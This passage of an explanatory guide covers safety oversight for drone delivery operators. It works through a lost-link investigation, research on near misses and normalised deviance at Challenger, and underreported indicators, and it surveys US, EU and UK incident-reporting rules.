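| Suspension | A failed barrier, or an unexplained event that could injure someone | No flights on the affected route or software version | Duty manager, at once | The same, plus a review by someone outside operations |
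| Grounding | A serious injury, an unexplained crash, or a dangerous fault that every drone may share | No flights at all | Anyone on shift, at once | The same, plus the chief executive's written approval and any consent the regulator requires |

Anyone on shift can stop the fleet, but only the chief executive can restart it. Stopping is easier because an hour's unnecessary pause delays some parcels, while flying for an hour when the fleet should have been stopped may hurt someone. A rule like this might have held back the second Amazon drone before it hit the crane in Tolleson.

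The harm an event caused is a poor guide to the right level of investigation. Perren and colleagues cite advice from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which ranks incidents and near misses by how likely they are to recur and the worst harm a recurrence could cause. A drone that misses a cyclist by a metre therefore ranks above one that breaks a propeller in an empty field, if both events are equally likely to recur.

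When the company imposes the restriction, it should also write down the conditions for returning to service. If it waits until customers are complaining, it may settle for whatever evidence it has by then.

### Lost links on one route

Suppose that over three months, one of the company's ten routes has 8 lost links in 1,500 flights. The safety case assumes one per 1,000 flights, so the expected number is 1.5. Each time, the drone either holds its position until it reconnects or flies home automatically, and it returns undamaged.

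The fleet as a whole had 21 lost links against an expected 15, and a total at least that high would happen by chance about one time in twelve. Eight or more on a given route would happen by chance about one time in 6,000. Since the company watches ten routes, the probability of such a cluster on at least one of them is about 1 in 600, which is still too low to dismiss the cluster as coincidence.

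The analyst copies the raw logs and confirms that the timeout is still five seconds and that no logs are missing. The eight events involved seven different drones and two software versions, so a faulty antenna or a bad update is unlikely. All eight happened along the same 300 metres, and seven happened between 5 and 8 p.m., when only 30% of the route's flights take place. Evening congestion on the mobile network is a better explanation than a new building, which would block the signal all day.

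During those hours, the route had 7 lost links in 450 flights, more than 15 times the assumed rate. The safety case also assumes that the automatic return works 99% of the time. Together, the two assumptions imply a lost link followed by a failed return once in 100,000 flights. At the evening rate of lost links, this combination would occur about once in 6,400. The eight safe outcomes are weak evidence for the 99% figure, because eight successes in eight attempts are also consistent with a failure rate as high as 31%.

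That afternoon, the safety manager stops flights on the route between 5 and 8 p.m. This cuts about 150 flights a month, or 3% of the company's deliveries. Flights at other times continue because their rate of one lost link in 1,050 flights matches the safety case. If the company had only monitored the route more closely, people under it would have remained exposed to the higher risk. Grounding the fleet would have stopped thousands of flights that showed no sign of the problem.

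Lost links are rare, so the analyst also counts gaps in the link of more than one second. These occur on 20% of evening flights along the affected stretch and on about 2% of flights elsewhere. One other route has never had a lost link but has these gaps on 8% of its evening flights, so the safety manager monitors it more closely. The investigation then finds that the company did its radio survey on a weekday morning, so the survey was accurate but could not support a claim about evenings.

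The company fits its drones with a second modem that uses a different network. It makes 60 evening test flights over the affected stretch without parcels, with one operator watching each drone. The old network has gaps on 12 of those flights, about the same share as before, but the drone always has at least one working link. If the second modem had made no difference, the chance of completing 60 flights without losing the link would be less than one in 600,000. Without the gaps on the old network, the result might only have meant that the company tested on quiet evenings.

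Sixty flights are too few to show that the link is lost on no more than one flight in 1,000. By the rule of three, that would take 3,000 flights without a lost link, or twenty months of evening flying on this route. The safety manager reopens the route anyway, because the company knows the cause and has tested the repair under the same conditions. The revised safety case includes a new indicator to check whether the repair lasts.

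| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Lost links occur on at most 1 in 1,000 flights | The same limit applies to every route and to every three-hour period of the day |
| Evidence | A survey on a weekday morning | Surveys in each period, repeated when the network changes, and the test flights |
| Main assumption | One network has enough capacity | The two networks rarely have gaps on the same flight |
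| Indicator | Lost links per 1,000 flights on each route | The same, split by period, plus the number of flights with gaps on both networks |

If the second network has gaps on 2% of flights and the two networks are independent, 0.4% of evening flights should have gaps on both. That is 0.6 flights a month, and the company investigates if it counts three or more in a month. The count would reach three by chance in about 2% of months. If the networks share a mast or a cable and 5% of evening flights have gaps on both, the count will reach three in 98% of months.

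### Near misses judged as successes

Another manager might have concluded from the same eight lost links that the automatic return was working well. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this way of thinking in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked business students, NASA staff and space contractors to judge a fictional project manager who was launching an uncrewed spacecraft. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a peer review and not investigated a possible design flaw.

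Participants read one of three endings. In the first, the mission went well. In the second, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft could keep transmitting because of where the sun happened to be. In the third, the sun happened to be in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost. The manager made the same decisions in all three, and participants rated those decisions about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission.

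In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on. They learned there was a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, and such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Half also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three-quarters of that half chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others. Both halves put the risk at 40%, so those who knew about the earlier storms seem to have become more comfortable with the same risk.

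One objection is that surviving a storm is evidence about the danger. Suppose someone thinks the true chance of wheel failure is equally likely to be 40% or 5%. After three storms without damage, the probability that it is 40% falls from 50% to 20%, and driving on becomes more reasonable. Such updating can't explain the choices of participants who still believed the 40% figure, but some may have repeated the number without fully trusting it. Participants also risked nothing themselves. If they knew only that the rover had survived earlier storms, they may have had no reason to think of those drives as near misses.

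How a near miss is described seems to matter. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became more cautious when an account emphasised how nearly harm had occurred, and less cautious when it emphasised only that harm had been avoided. An incident report should therefore say "the drone lost its link and had one barrier left" instead of "the drone returned safely".

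*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), by Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, found a similar pattern in US airlines' records from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents and obviously dangerous near misses, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger. The study was observational, so other differences between the events may account for part of the result.

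### Accepted deviations before the Challenger accident

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had first found an O-ring eroded by hot gas in 1981, after the shuttle program's second flight, although the design allowed for no erosion.

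In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed the decisions that followed. After the first damage, engineers ran tests and calculations and concluded that the seal would hold even with more erosion than they had seen. They accepted the risk and came to expect erosion. When later flights brought deeper erosion, or gas leaking past the first ring, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's rules, so a search for broken rules would have found little.

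On one space shuttle flight before the Challenger accident, an O-ring eroded a third of the way through its radius, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission on the accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the damage showed that nobody fully understood the joint. A drone company would make the same mistake if it treated every lost link that ended in a safe return as proof of a safety margin.

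The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation, and Challenger launched at about 36°F (2°C). The discussion of temperature had concentrated on flights with damage, and damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather. Including the undamaged flights makes the link with temperature much clearer. All four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below had damaged O-rings in these joints, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer launches whose boosters NASA had recovered.

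Some engineers plainly did not regard the risk as normal that evening, and managers overruled them. Critics of Vaughan can also argue from this that an explanation based on culture lets those managers off too lightly. Vaughan replies that NASA's culture demanded numerical proof of danger, which the engineers could not supply overnight. Her account also covers a single case, chosen because it ended in disaster. Organisations accept many deviations that never lead to an accident, and a history of Challenger cannot show what share of them are dangerous. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 found a similar history of accepted damage from falling foam, but that case too came to attention because of an accident.

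Vaughan's account still suggests a precaution that takes little effort. Each time the company accepts a deviation, it can record the original limit, the reason for the exception and the date it expires. Anyone who wants to renew the exception then has to compare the latest data with the original limit instead of with last month's exception.

### Indicators used as targets

An indicator becomes less reliable when managers reward people for improving it, because the easiest way to improve it is often to change how people count. Staff may, for example, report less. In *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (2008), Tahira Probst, Ty Brubaker and Anthony Barsotti compared injuries with official logs at 38 construction companies. In companies with a poor safety climate, the logs omitted 81% of the injuries they should have included, compared with 47% in companies with a good one. A company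 with fewer recorded injuries could therefore be more dangerous than one with more.

A drone company can find unreported events by comparing staff reports with the events its software logs automatically. Suppose the logs contain 40 hard landings in each of two years, and staff report 30 of them in the first year and 12 in the second. The share that staff report has fallen from 75% to 30%, so someone who looked only at the reports would wrongly conclude that hard landings had become much less common.

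A company can detect narrower definitions more easily if it keeps the raw measurements, because it can then calculate the old and new versions of an indicator side by side for a year. To check whether easier routes explain an improvement, it can apply the current rate on each type of route to the original mix of flights. Suppose city routes have 4 lost links per 1,000 flights and suburban routes have 1. If the share of city flights falls from half to a fifth, the overall rate falls from 2.5 to 1.6 per 1,000 even though neither type of route has improved. With the original mix, the rate would still be 2.5.

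An independent reviewer with no stake in the result should choose which closed cases to reopen for these checks, including some at random, and should have the authority to delay a return to service. The presidential commission found that safety staff at some NASA centres reported to the organisations whose work they were supposed to check. A small drone company may not be able to afford a separate safety department, but it could exchange reviewers with another operator.

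Confidential reporting can reveal what staff will not tell their managers. In Britain, the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP), an independent charity, has taken reports from aviation since 1982 and now also takes them from drone operators. Its staff know who the reporter is, so they can ask follow-up questions, but they remove identifying details before raising the matter with a company or regulator. NASA runs a similar scheme in the United States, where the FAA usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days.

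Reports of this kind can reveal a workaround or pressure to fly that no log would show. They can't be used to measure how common these problems are, because people choose whether to report. A rise in reports may mean that the operation has become more dangerous or that staff have come to trust the scheme. Confidentiality is harder to maintain in a company with only six operators, where colleagues may recognise an event from its details. For these reasons, a company should never set a target for the number of reports.

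### Legal reporting duties and Part 108

Under the general US rules now in force, the company would probably not have to report its eight lost links. eCFR's *Safety event reporting* requires the remote pilot of a small drone flown under Part 107 to report to the FAA within ten days if an operation causes a serious injury, a loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone.

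The NTSB requires immediate notice of accidents. For a drone, an accident means a death, a serious injury, or substantial damage to an aircraft that holds an airworthiness certificate. The NTSB also requires immediate notice of certain serious incidents, such as a failure of the flight controls, a collision in flight, or more than $25,000 of damage to other property. A company's waiver may add other duties.

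The FAA's proposed Part 108 would require more. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS stands for beyond visual line of sight), operators would report each drone's flight hours, failures of automated data services, security breaches that cause a loss of control, and any operation that does more than $500 of damage to property. They would also report "loss of control or communication", unplanned landings, and malfunctions that lead to flights into unauthorised areas. If the condition about unauthorised areas applies only to malfunctions, the company would have to report all eight lost links. If it applies to all three kinds of event, the company would report only the lost links that led to a drone entering an unauthorised area. The final rule may differ on this point.

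The FAA published the proposal for that rule on 7 August 2025 and missed its 7 December 2026 deadline for issuing the final version. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the rule was still under federal review on the morning of 8 December. The drone industry's trade association has asked for provisions on how companies that now fly under waivers would move to the new system. None of the proposed reporting duties apply until the FAA issues the rule and it takes effect.

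European Union law covers more events that cause no harm. Regulation 376/2014 gives people working in aviation 72 hours to report listed occurrences that may pose a significant risk to safety. Their organisation then has another 72 hours to inform the authority. If the organisation identifies a risk, it must send the authority a preliminary analysis within 30 days and normally a final one within three months. The regulation limits when employers can punish staff for what they report. It exempts drones that need neither a certificate nor a declaration, unless the event kills or seriously injures someone or involves a crewed aircraft. The United Kingdom kept this law, with some changes, when it left the EU. Under both versions, the duty to report a lost link therefore depends on the type of operation and the danger the lost link created.

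The table compares these duties with those for automated road vehicles.

| | Drones | Automated road vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| United States, in force | Immediate notice of accidents and listed incidents; a report within ten days of injury or damage under Part 107 | Crash reports to NHTSA, with some states adding their own duties |
| United States, proposed | Part 108, including some losses of communication | Federal requirements for how the vehicles behave |
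| United Kingdom, in force | Listed occurrences within 72 hours, with exemptions for some drones | The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, only in part |
| United Kingdom, planned | Not covered here | Detailed duties under the 2024 Act |
| European Union, in force | Listed occurrences within 72 hours, with exemptions for some drones | Reports by manufacturers to the authority that approved the vehicle |

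NHTSA's standing order, amended in 2025, requires companies to report the most serious crashes within five days and many others monthly. California also requires reports of some events that don't involve a crash, such as hard braking. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported that the federal government was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, but these are not yet law.

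EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to monitor them in service and report safety problems to the approval authority. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to demand safety data from companies and to appoint inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. The government has been aiming to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, and much of the detail depends on further regulations.

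Perren and colleagues' proposal, which predates the Act, comes closest to testing a safety case in service. Manufacturers would send regular reports, for example every six months, and would tell the regulator immediately if an event invalidated the safety case. They also describe a United Nations working group's plan for companies to report as soon as their data show that a safety margin has shrunk. Under that rule, the company would have to report the links lost in the evening even though every drone returned.

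The same proposal sets out penalties that range from informal warnings and fines to the withdrawal of authorisation. It suggests that regulators treat prompt, voluntary reporting as a reason for leniency. If a company withholds the context of an event, the regulator may have to assume a higher risk and impose a more disruptive penalty. That gives companies a reason to report early, provided regulators do not punish the companies that report most.
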